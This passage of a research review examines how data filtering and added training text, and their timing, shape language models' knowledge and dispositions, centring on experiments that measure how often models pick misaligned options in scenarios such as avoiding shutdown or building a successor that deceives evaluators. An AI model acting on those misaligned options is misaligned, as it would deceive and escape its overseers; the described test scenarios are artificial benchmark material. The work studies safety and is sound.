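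Glarou and Jaggi then compared starting the suppression at the beginning of training, after 20% of it and after 60%. They kept the number of suppression steps the same and adjusted the strength so that the damage to general text was similar. The table gives the tokens needed for relearning, as a multiple of what filtering alone required, and the increase in loss on biology questions, which they wanted to keep small.

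| Model size | Start of suppression | Relearning, relative to filtering alone | Increase in biology loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% | 3.05 | 1.01 |
| 113 million | 20% | 3.01 | 0.90 |
| 113 million | 60% | 3.67 | 1.18 |
| 224 million | 0% | 4.07 | 0.73 |
| 224 million | 20% | 6.11 | 0.72 |
| 224 million | 60% | 6.78 | 0.96 |
| 521 million | 0% | 13.53 | 0.70 |
| 521 million | 60% | 16.01 | 1.02 |

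Starting at 60% slowed relearning the most at every model size, but it also hurt performance on biology the most. Starting at 20% made no difference to relearning in the smallest model. The advantage of a late start shrank in the largest of the three models, where suppression from the beginning gave about 85% as much resistance to relearning with less harm to biology performance.

The difference from Rathi and Radford's result may come from what each intervention does to the weights. Suppression lowers the probability of medical text, and ordinary training afterwards can gradually undo that change, so more of it remains at the end if suppression happens late. Omitting text makes no such change, so starting later only means that the model has already learned more from the text being omitted.

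Suppression can work even on a model that already knows the subject. In a test on a model with 113 million weights, Glarou and Jaggi also suppressed medical text during the last 40% of an unfiltered run. This too made relearning harder, although combining suppression with filtering gave a better balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. A developer who already has an unfiltered checkpoint might therefore get more from suppressing medical text in the final phase than from leaving it out. However, the model was very small, and Glarou and Jaggi warn that a larger one might have enough capacity to keep its medical knowledge despite the suppression.

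At 1 billion weights, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after training on only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, and the suppressed model after 2.09 million. Both are far below the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used, probably in part because the two teams measured different things. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could quickly lower its loss on medical papers by learning how they are written, whereas answering expert questions requires specific facts.

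### When the model last trained on the subject

Training order can also change how quickly a model relearns something it has met before. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that consists of a single number, $\theta$, which starts at zero. It trains once on a target example whose label $Y$ is either 1 or −1, and on many other examples whose label is always 0. If $k$ other examples follow the target example and $\eta$ is the step size, training ends at

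$$\theta = \eta\,(1-\eta)^k\,Y$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1. If the target example comes last, $\theta$ ends at ±0.1, and the model needs 18 more steps on that example to bring its loss below 0.01. If 50 other examples follow, $\theta$ ends at about ±0.0005, and relearning takes 19 steps, the same as for a model that never trained on the target example. The sign of $\theta$ still reveals the label exactly, so the information remains even though it no longer speeds up relearning.

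Language models showed a similar tendency. Rosati and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights on a stream of text, placing a fixed amount of text from a target task at different points in the stream. In both tasks they tried, news classification and text generation, the later the target text came, the less further training the model tended to need to recover the task.

This gives some support to final-phase filtering, which also puts other text between the model's last training on a subject and its release. But the single-number model overstates the effect, because all its other examples pull $\theta$ back towards zero, whereas text about cooking or law doesn't contradict what a model knows about viruses. In the language-model runs, the target text came in one block, but a model with a late filter would have trained on the subject repeatedly through the first nine tenths of training,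 so the final phase would have much more knowledge to remove.

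## Experiments on text about AI and the behaviour of the trained model

Developers may want a filter to change a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do in a kind of situation, as well as what it knows. These don't necessarily change together. A model trained on many stories about machines that resist being switched off can continue such a story, but it won't necessarily choose to resist shutdown when a prompt addresses it as an AI.

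If most of the text about AI in a model's training data shows AI systems behaving badly, the model may predict bad behaviour from itself when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they tested it by training models that differ almost only in what their training text contains about AI. Their experiments include filtering text about AI throughout the training run and comparing the effects of adding such text early and late.

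### The models and the test

The models have 6.9 billion weights. The team trained them on 500 billion tokens of web text, then mid-trained them on 50 billion more. During mid-training, the learning rate rose again to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. Half of the mid-training mixture was long web documents, almost half came from a curated web dataset, and 1 billion tokens were multiple-choice exercises. For the unfiltered model, the team started from the unfiltered checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues had saved before their final phase.

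To write the test, the team gave texts on AI safety to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and had it produce short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action always has a practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding a shutdown. Of the 4,174 scenarios, 2,671 are based on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and the forecast *AI 2027*, and 1,503 on a textbook.

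In one scenario, the AI has to design its successor. The aligned option is to give the successor the goals in the developers' official specification, even if the AI's own preferences disappear. The misaligned option is to build a successor that is loyal to the AI's own values but appears to evaluators to follow the specification.

To test a model before post-training, the team used prompts that tell it that it is an AI and stop where the letter of the answer should come. They asked every question in four wordings, each with the options in both orders, and averaged the eight results. The misalignment rate is the share of answers in which the model chooses the misaligned option, so a model that guesses at random scores 50%.

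The team checked the answer key with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Some of the few disagreements look like errors in the key. In one, the option marked misaligned is to hold back ideas that could help researchers build particularly dangerous models.

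### Filtering text about AI from the whole run

For the filtered model, the team applied a blocklist to the training data in both phases. Some terms flagged a document on their own: the names of AI companies and safety organisations, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical terms such as "transformer". Others, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a term from a second list, such as "kills" or "dangerous".

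The team wanted the list to catch all 230 documents in a labelled sample that showed misaligned AI, or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final version flagged 9.30% of the general pretraining data and 7.88% of the mid-training data. Many of the flagged documents must be false alarms. The software matches words without regard to context, so it presumably also removed pages about electrical transformers. The team replaced the removed documents with repeats from the rest of the data.

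Filtering throughout the whole run lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. It can therefore change how a model answers questions about its own conduct, as well as questions about biology or medicine.

It is less clear which part of the removed text was responsible, because the blocklist also took out neutral, favourable and purely technical writing about AI. A second test, TRAIT, measures personality with 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on its "dark" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). The team thinks this is because a model that has learned little about how an AI system should behave answers closer to random. But the filtered model moved away from random answers on the scenarios, so this alone doesn't explain both results.

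Most of the filter's advantage disappeared in post-training. The team fine-tuned every model on the same 2.15 million conversations and then trained it on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate on the article questions to 34.9% but left the filtered model's almost unchanged at 30.8%, so the gap shrank from 14 points to 4. With a short system prompt (an instruction the developer places before the conversation), the gap was 6 to 10 points, depending on the prompt's wording.

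### Adding text about AI

The team also tried adding text instead of removing it. For each scenario based on an article, it had language models write thousands of documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes one of the two actions. Each document explains why the AI chose that action over the other. The documents take forms such as research papers, news reports, lectures and science fiction, and they paraphrase the test's answer options. The almost 15 million documents total about 11 billion tokens and are split nearly evenly between aligned and misaligned actions. The team generated none for the textbook scenarios, so those scenarios show whether an effect carries over to questions the documents don't cover.

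Two more models were trained on unfiltered data plus this synthetic text, which made up about 1% of the total (5 billion tokens in general pretraining and 500 million in mid-training). The aligned documents lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. The misaligned documents raised it only from 45% to 51% on the article questions and left it at 40% on the textbook questions.

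Adding 1% of aligned text had more than twice as large an effect on the article questions as removing over 9% of the data. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because the aligned documents show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, while the filtered model was trained on very few examples of such decisions.

But the synthetic text had an advantage over natural text, because the team designed it around the test. The textbook questions rule out that the model merely learned the answers to particular questions. It may still have gained a more general familiarity with such questions, since a single model wrote both sets, on similar themes and with the same kind of contrast between the two options.

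A comparison with fiction suggests that the similarity between the scenario documents and the test matters. The team also mid-trained filtered models on two other mixtures. One was 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other was 346 million tokens of new stories about a virtuous character identified by a special token. Both had much less effect than the scenario documents. The team gives two possible explanations, that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery and that the scenario documents are closer to the test. The second would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that added text helps most on tasks it resembles.

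### When the added text arrives

To study timing, the team varied when three pairs of models saw the synthetic text. The first pair, described above, had it throughout training, about 5.5 billion tokens in total. The second pair had only the 500 million tokens in mid-training. The third pair had none until after mid-training, when it received 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining, half of them synthetic text and half repeated from mid-training. In this last stage, the learning rate rose again to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ and then fell back to zero.

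The table gives the misalignment rates. All the models trained on unfiltered data except the filtered one, which is included for comparison. The last two columns give the rates on the article questions after post-training, first without a system prompt and then with one that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Change to the training text | Synthetic tokens | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
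|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Whole-run filtering | 0 | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned text throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned text in mid-training | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned text in continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned text throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
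| Misaligned text in mid-training | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned text in continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Before post-training, the later the text was introduced, the more it raised or lowered the rate of misaligned answers. Continued pretraining nearly eliminated these answers with a tenth of the synthetic text used for the first pair.

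The AdamW weighting would not have predicted this. If the weight decay was 0.1, as in O'Brien and colleagues' runs, the roughly 240 steps of continued pretraining make up about 0.3% of the weighted average of updates, compared with about an eighth for mid-training. But the weighting measures only the size of updates, and half of the text in those steps pushed the model in the same direction. A small push may also be enough to change a choice between two letters, because the answer flips once the other letter becomes more probable.

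The model trained on synthetic text throughout and the model trained on it only in mid-training saw the same synthetic text in mid-training, but the first had already seen 5 billion tokens of such text. Oddly, these extra tokens slightly raised the base model's misalignment rate in the aligned case, from 6.0% to 9.2%. In the misaligned case, they lowered it from 67.2% to 50.8%, although they were all about AI systems behaving badly.

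Recency can't explain a difference between two models with the same final phase. The model with misaligned text throughout may have learned less from the late documents because it already predicted such text well, so each one produced a smaller gradient. But its misalignment rate dropped substantially during the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, while the share of misaligned text stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their set-up that would account for the drop, and say they have no clear explanation.

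Post-training changed the order. Without a system prompt, aligned text throughout gave the lowest rate (13.2%), followed by continued pretraining (15.2%) and mid-training (24.2%). Tice and colleagues write that mid-training alone captures the majority of the benefit, which is true of the base models. After post-training, mid-training achieved about half of the reduction from aligned text throughout when there was no system prompt, and between 69% and 81% of that reduction with one of the three system prompts they tried. Continued pretraining achieved about 91% of it without a system prompt.

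Misaligned text added late in training also had a lasting effect, leaving the post-trained models about 10 points above the unfiltered baseline. When the misaligned text was present throughout pretraining, the post-trained model ended up below the baseline. The team mentions earlier work in which early exposure to undesirable text made the behaviour easier to remove in post-training. If that explains this result, filtering the whole run could make post-training harder, but one pair of models is weak evidence for this.

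### Why this is not a test of late filtering

All the late interventions in the timing study add text. None of the models had text about AI filtered out of mid-training alone. Geodesic Research, which ran the study, gives the full list of released models on the page for *sfm_unfiltered_cpt_alignment_upsampled_base*, and every model with filtered mid-training started from a checkpoint with filtered pretraining. The list also has no model with filtered general pretraining and unfiltered mid-training. As with O'Brien and colleagues' biology filters, we have two of the four possible runs, so we can't calculate $R$.

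The results for added text can't replace the missing run. Training on half a billion tokens of documents in which an AI refuses to deceive its developers pushes the model towards refusing too, whereas leaving out documents about deceptive AI doesn't push it towards any particular answer.

The blocklist also removed far more text from general pretraining (about 46.5 billion tokens) than from mid-training (about 3.4 billion), judging by the number of unique tokens that remained. Filtering mid-training alone would remove about 7% of the flagged text. If that produced 7% of the effect of filtering the whole run, the misalignment rate would fall by about one point on either set of questions. That is less than the unfiltered model's standard error across the eight prompt formats, which was about two points.

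The misaligned models are the best argument for expecting more than that. Text about misbehaving AI systems had a larger and more lasting effect when the model trained on it only at the end, so removing such text from the end might matter more than one would expect from its quantity. But those models trained on documents that the team had designed around the test, and these documents supplied half the tokens in the continued-pretraining stage. The text that a filter would remove from an ordinary final phase is mostly technical or journalistic, and the model has already trained on more than ten times as much of it before that phase begins.

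### Filtering and adding together

In an appendix, the team repeated the three aligned arms on filtered data to test whether filtering still helps once a developer adds aligned text. The table gives the rates on the article questions for these arms and for the earlier unfiltered versions.

| Aligned text added | Data | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
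|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Unfiltered | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Throughout | Filtered | 4.2% | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| Mid-training | Unfiltered | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Mid-training | Filtered | 2.3% | 20.4% | 12.6% |
| Continued pretraining | Unfiltered | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Continued pretraining | Filtered | 2.8% | 11.9% | 12.4% |

In the base models, filtering removed another 4 to 5 points when the aligned text was included throughout or in mid-training, but none when it was included in continued pretraining. After post-training, the difference between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared. Averaged over the three arms, the filtered models were 1.6 points better without a system prompt and practically equal with one, and neither version was better in every comparison.

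Tice and colleagues conclude that the small gain isn't worth the trouble of filtering or the risk of losing useful text. In a comment on the LessWrong post for *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the team also argues against filtering because models that know little about misalignment would be worse at helping with alignment research and at informing people about the risks of AI. The team does see a use for narrow filters, such as ones that remove detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching.

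This result also limits how much a late filter could help in practice. A developer who can remove text about AI from the final mixture can just as easily add aligned documents to it, and once those are added, even filtering the whole run barely changes the results on this test.

### Effects on capability and on other tests

The aligned text lowered the post-trained models' average score across seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. The unfiltered model averaged 49%, the model with aligned text throughout averaged 45%, and the two models with aligned text added late averaged 47% each. Filtering alone lowered the average by about one point.

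Some scores fell by more than the averages. With aligned text throughout, the score fell from 85% to 74% on ARC-Easy and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing gives 50%. The two late models lost 6 points on MMLU. Tice and colleagues suspect that any added text would have lowered some of these scores, because the makers of the web dataset had tuned it on several of the same benchmarks. Reduced ability can't explain the low misalignment rates, since the rate would move towards 50% if a model understood the scenarios less well.

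On the personality test, training on aligned text lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but had little effect on the Big Five traits, such as openness and extraversion. Post-training then removed most of the differences in Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

The team also tested whether good initial dispositions protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. All four became broadly misaligned, and neither filtering nor aligned text consistently protected them.

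### Objections and the authors' replies

Choosing between two described actions is very different from acting. A model could pick the aligned option because it recognises which answer people would approve of, but behave differently when it has tools and a long task. Tice and colleagues accept this and say that they measure propensities, not execution. They chose to train many weak models rather than a few strong ones, and the weak models cannot do realistic tasks. They also note that models with emergent misalignment scored much higher on the scenarios, which shows that the test responds to misalignment from another source.

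Small changes to a prompt can affect the result as much as months of training. A system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant lowered Llama 2 7B's rate from 44.1% to 18.8%, a larger change than filtering data throughout the training run produced in any of Tice and colleagues' models.

A preference for the first option could also exaggerate the effect of the filter. The team used both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for the first option. But the preference would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If the filtered model had started choosing the first option 60% of the time, regardless of content, its rate would have risen from 31% to about 35%. To reach the unfiltered model's 45%, it would have had to choose the first option about 86% of the time. In most of the team's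 prompts, the first option was chosen between 40% and 60% of the time.

A more serious weakness is that the team trained each model only once. The standard errors cover only the eight prompt formats, so they don't measure how much the rates would vary if the team trained the same model again. Tice and colleagues reply that a full run costs about $35,000, that other research has found training to be fairly stable from run to run, and that they tested checkpoints throughout mid-training. The 36-point effect of aligned text is probably too large to be chance, but the 2-point difference between adding it throughout and adding it in continued pretraining could be. Continued pretraining takes only 1 billion tokens, so the team could have repeated at least that stage cheaply.

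A December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that harmless further fine-tuning made post-trained models revert towards the misalignment rates they had before post-training. After repeating the test with more data, the team withdrew this claim and wrote that it had been "mostly reading tea leaves". In the later version, fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of coding and multiple-choice exercises left all the models' misalignment rates roughly the same as after post-training.

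The timing study also varies the amount and concentration of aligned text. The arm with aligned text throughout training used eleven times as many synthetic tokens as either late arm. The two late arms used equal amounts, but the text made up about 1% of the mixture in mid-training and 50% in continued pretraining. The strong effect of continued pretraining could therefore come from concentration as much as from lateness. The team acknowledges the unequal amounts but counts them in favour of late insertion, since less text achieved a similar result. It also notes that misalignment rates mostly settled early in mid-training, which suggests that even 500 million tokens may be more than necessary. Neither point separates the effect of timing from that of concentration.

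The billion tokens of multiple-choice exercises in mid-training may also have distorted the results. The team included them to familiarise the base models with the test format. Every model trained on such exercises, so they alone can't explain the differences between the arms. But a model that has just practised finding the correct answer may treat each scenario as an exam question, which could change what the test measures. The continued pretraining and mid-training arms also differ in when the exercises appeared, which was before the synthetic text in the former and alongside it in the latter.

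The experiments may underestimate the effect of post-training. The team's safety examples mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests, whereas the scenarios are about deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise in misalignment after post-training to this mismatch. The rise was largest when the aligned text came in mid-training (from 6.0% to 24.2% on unfiltered data). They also left out reinforcement learning, which is now common at leading developers, and say that more extensive or better-targeted post-training might remove more of the pretraining effect.

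AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training affects a model's alignment far more than pretraining text does. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Tice and colleagues' results contradict the strongest form of this view, since some of their models were still more than 30 points apart after identical post-training.

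Their reference models give it some support, though. The released OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights had a misalignment rate of 15.2% without a system prompt, the same rate that Tice and colleagues reached by adding aligned text in continued pretraining. OLMo 2 had a rate of 17.3% without the system prompt and 7.7% with it. Both models were trained on far more text than Tice and colleagues' models and had more thorough post-training, and neither published recipe included a stage of training on such aligned documents.

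## Experiments on when safety data starts and whether its effects last

Tice and colleagues found that text about AI can have a large effect when it is added late, and that post-training can then remove part of that effect. Other teams have studied safety data more generally. Some varied when it enters pretraining, while others trained a model on documents about desirable conduct and then checked how much of the effect survived further training.

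### An early comparison in a small model

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal information such as names and email addresses, and code that breaks Python's official style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text, and they tried five ways of using the ratings.

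One of the five was filtering, which drops the worst-rated documents and repeats the rest until the token budget runs out. Another, conditional training, keeps all the text but puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line. After training, the developer starts the model's output with the "good" marker. This way, the model can learn from bad text without imitating it.

The team scored 4,096 samples from each model. Conditional training from the start lowered the average score for offensive language from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a 13-fold reduction. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted output on all three tasks, but on two of them it lowered general ability the most.

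To test a late start, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models saved after 50% and 90% of training and used the ratings only for the remaining tokens. For personal information, the score counts detected items per character of output. Conditional training gave a score of 0.0013 when used for the whole run, 0.0018 for the last half and 0.0023 for the last tenth, so the model with the latest start leaked about 1.8 times as much as the one with the earliest. The gap was wider when another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke leaks. The whole-run model took ten rounds of these prompts to reach the score that a late-start model reached after one.

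In this experiment, unlike in the biology and AI studies, the team trained some models on unfiltered text first and on filtered text afterwards. Across all five methods, the advantage of starting early tended to be larger for the more effective ones. Filtering was among the most effective, so filtering late probably fell well short of filtering throughout.

A low learning rate doesn't explain the weaker late results, because the team reset the schedule and retuned the rate before each late phase. For offensive language, filtering over the last half of the run used the same rate as full pretraining, 5 × 10⁻⁴. But the models were tiny, and all three tasks concern the form of the output. A model can stop writing email addresses without losing knowledge of any subject, so the result is better evidence about changing what a model tends to write than about removing hazardous knowledge.

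*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an earlier test of late filtering, in which the language model GPT-2 went through an additional phase of pretraining on non-toxic web documents. A matching phase on toxic documents served as a comparison. Because GPT-2 had already finished its original pretraining, the test can measure the effects of late filtering but can't compare them with those of filtering from the start.

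### Later starts in a larger model

Korbak and colleagues concluded that developers should use human preferences from the start of training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reached a less uniform conclusion. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. They also tested the models after post-training, which Korbak and colleagues had not done.

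Their safety data comes from *Safety Pretraining* (2025) by Maini and colleagues, who rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. A language model with 8 billion weights rewrites harmful web pages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger. The worst pages become conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and, where possible, offers a safe alternative. One version of the method also inserts a special marker into harmful text at about 5% of token positions, chosen at random.

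Sam and colleagues introduced this data at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text that had passed a safety filter, so the model that never received this data represents filtering throughout training.

The researchers generated text in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token from the ten most probable ones. SafeBeam, which needs the markers, follows ten candidate continuations at once and discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. The table shows which starting point for the safety data gave the lowest rate.

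| Model tested | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics | 20%, with 0% close to it | 0% |
| Attacked with optimised strings of characters | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, introducing the safety data at the start of pretraining worked best, except against the optimised attacks. Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam depends on a reliable association between the marker and harmful text, which longer training strengthens. Results from a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations support this, since it separated safe from harmful text best when the marked data was present from the start.

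For ordinary sampling, they suggest that a model integrates safety data more deeply once it has learned the basics of language, but they did not test this explanation. It would fit Glarou and Jaggi's finding that suppression slowed relearning most when it began at 60%, although suppression is a different intervention.

Using safety data from the start didn't reduce general ability. The model trained this way averaged 37.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for the model trained on safe text only. The largest difference was on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. Rewriting harmful pages may preserve facts that deleting the pages would lose, but the extra synthetic text may also have helped for other reasons.

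Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the timing comparison is confounded because models that started on safety data earlier also trained on more of it. They reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, which is a fair point against a pure quantity effect. However, they appear to have trained only one model per start time, and their error bars cover repeated sampling from the same model. An irregular pattern across four runs could also be due to chance.

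### How far this is from a final phase

The latest switch in this study came at 60% of training, and that model trained on the new mixture for 240 billion tokens. An anneal over the last 5% to 10% would have lasted only 30 to 60 billion. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen with a switch at 90% or 95%. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment, the model that switched for only the last tenth of training did clearly worse than the one that switched for the last half, so the number of tokens after the switch could matter.

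The order of the data is a bigger obstacle. Sam and colleagues' late-start models trained first on filtered text, and harmful subjects appeared in their data only after the switch, in rewritten or marked form. Final-phase filtering reverses that order. Of the four possible runs, the late starts most resemble the one that filters only the general phase, except that their harmful material comes with warnings and refusals attached.

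None of the four models began on unfiltered web text, so the study can't show whether the advantage of a 20% or 60% start depends on the clean early phase. A developer with an ordinary unfiltered checkpoint therefore can't assume the same advantage.

### Why training only on safe text did worst

Safe-only training may do poorly because a base model continues whatever text it is given. If its training data contained neither harmful requests nor refusals, it has no examples of turning away from a harmful prompt and may write a fluent continuation from general knowledge. Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages provide examples of what to write instead. On this account, safe-only training fails because the data lacks good responses, and the absence of bad text would do no harm in itself.

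Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer a different explanation, in which the model needs the bad text itself to form a clear concept of it. They start from the idea that a neural network represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

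$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement value of 0 means that developers can change a concept without affecting the others, and a value near 1 means that it nearly coincides with another concept. Li and colleagues trained a toy network that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. When they made some features rare in the training data, those features were highly entangled, and their entanglement fell as they became more common.

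They then trained models with about 1 billion weights on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web dataset, plus posts from the forum 4chan that made up as much as 25% of the text. They kept the amount of clean text the same and trained two models on each mixture. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' output on a set of prompts called ToxiGen. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from the direction for toxicity while it generates text.

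| Method used to reduce toxicity | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |

Adding toxic text made the untreated model more toxic but every treated model less toxic. With weak steering, it barely raised the loss on general text, which was 2.65 against 2.63 for the clean model with the same treatment. With strong steering, the loss was 3.23 against 2.88, so the model reached its very low toxicity score partly by losing ordinary fluency. For most methods, the benefit of adding 4chan text peaked when it made up about 10% to 15% of the mixture, then shrank.

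Li and colleagues also attacked the models with optimised strings. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with toxic text. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With 200 prompts, the difference between the steered models is about one and a half standard errors, so it is weak evidence that toxic training text helps against attacks.

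Their explanation fits only part of Sam and colleagues' result. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the clean model was less toxic than the other model until they intervened, but Sam and colleagues' safe-only model was the least safe even as a base model. The missing refusals seem to explain the base model's result better. A clearer concept of harm could contribute after instruction tuning, but Sam and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, the method for which Li and colleagues found the smallest gain.

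If Li and colleagues are right, final-phase filtering could have an advantage over whole-run filtering, because the model should already have a distinct concept of harm that post-training can use when the filter starts. But they tested only toxicity and did not vary when the toxic text appeared. The argument also applies poorly to hazardous knowledge, because the developer doesn't want the model to represent that subject clearly at all.

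### Whether later training overrides the effect

Sam and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics, which is harmless but unrelated to safety. A harder test is whether the effect lasts when later training data works against it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, for mid-training on documents that describe how an AI system should behave.

The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow the Charter, a set of fair-allocation rules with no mention of price, or choose the cheapest crew, a motivation the team calls Coin. The team generated documents describing clerks of one kind or the other and mixed them in equal parts with ordinary mid-training text. They trained the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, on up to 1 billion tokens of this material.

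After a short round of general instruction tuning, each model trained on 8,192 examples of the assignment task. In the standard version, the fairest crew was always the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether the crew was chosen for fairness or cost. The team then tested the models on cases where the fairest crew was not the cheapest.

When the examples were ambiguous, mid-training determined which crew the model chose. GLM-4.5-Air chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens about the Charter, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on 190 million tokens about Coin. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the clerk passed over the Charter's crew for the cheapest one, and the share of Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%. The table compares such models with controls that had trained on unrelated text.

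| Model and amount of mid-training | Control, ambiguous examples | Charter mid-training, ambiguous examples | Control, 2% Coin examples | Charter mid-training, 2% Coin examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights, 50 million tokens | 22% | 65% | 8% | 9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights, 190 million tokens | 43% | 75% | 10% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million tokens | 37% | 90% | 5% | 13% |

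More mid-training helped very little. With 1 billion tokens of mid-training text about the Charter, GLM-4.5-Air still chose the Charter's crew only 17% of the time after training on the 2% of conflicting examples.

The collapse is less surprising given that the 164 conflicting examples are the only direct evidence about which motivation to follow. The other 98% are consistent with both. A model that fits all 8,192 examples has to choose the cheapest crew. Mid-training seems to have strongly affected which motivation the model followed when the later data fit both, but to have had little effect once that data included examples favoring one.

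The effect was also weaker in the opposite direction. After mid-training on Coin and 2% of examples favouring the Charter, GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the Charter's crew 38%. Baines and colleagues write that the conflicting examples reversed the preference both ways, but this result is a tie at most. The control model, given the same examples, chose the Charter's crew 77% of the time, so the Coin documents still had considerable influence.

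The team trained most configurations only once, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. Sampling error is small because each figure rests on 3,000 decisions. Chance is unlikely to explain the main result, since the same collapse occurred in three models of different sizes. The setting is a bigger concern because assigning imaginary crews is a narrow task, and earlier training hasn't taught the model to follow a fictional charter, as it might have taught it to be honest.

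### Rules that later training doesn't demonstrate

Developers hope that documents about good conduct will guide a model in situations that post-training never covers. Baines and colleagues tested this by describing all seven of the Charter's rules for choosing a crew in the mid-training documents but leaving two of them out of the fine-tuning examples. This time, every fine-tuning example followed the Charter.

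All the models learned the five demonstrated rules. On cases that depended on the other two rules, mid-training raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the larger Gemma 3 model. So what the models learned from the documents carried over to new situations, but unreliably.

Much of the benefit came from worked examples in the documents. In the 12-billion-parameter model, mid-training on the usual documents raised Charter choices after ambiguous fine-tuning from 22% to 65%. When the team replaced the worked examples with general descriptions of the rules, the figure rose only to 37%. This suggests that a model needs to read about specific decisions. Tice and colleagues similarly found that scenario documents had a larger effect than stories.

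A second setting gave a worse result. The team invented "Python 4", a dialect with odd rules such as two semicolons at the end of every line, and again demonstrated only some of the rules in fine-tuning. As fine-tuning went on, the models used the undemonstrated rules less, although nothing in the examples contradicted them.

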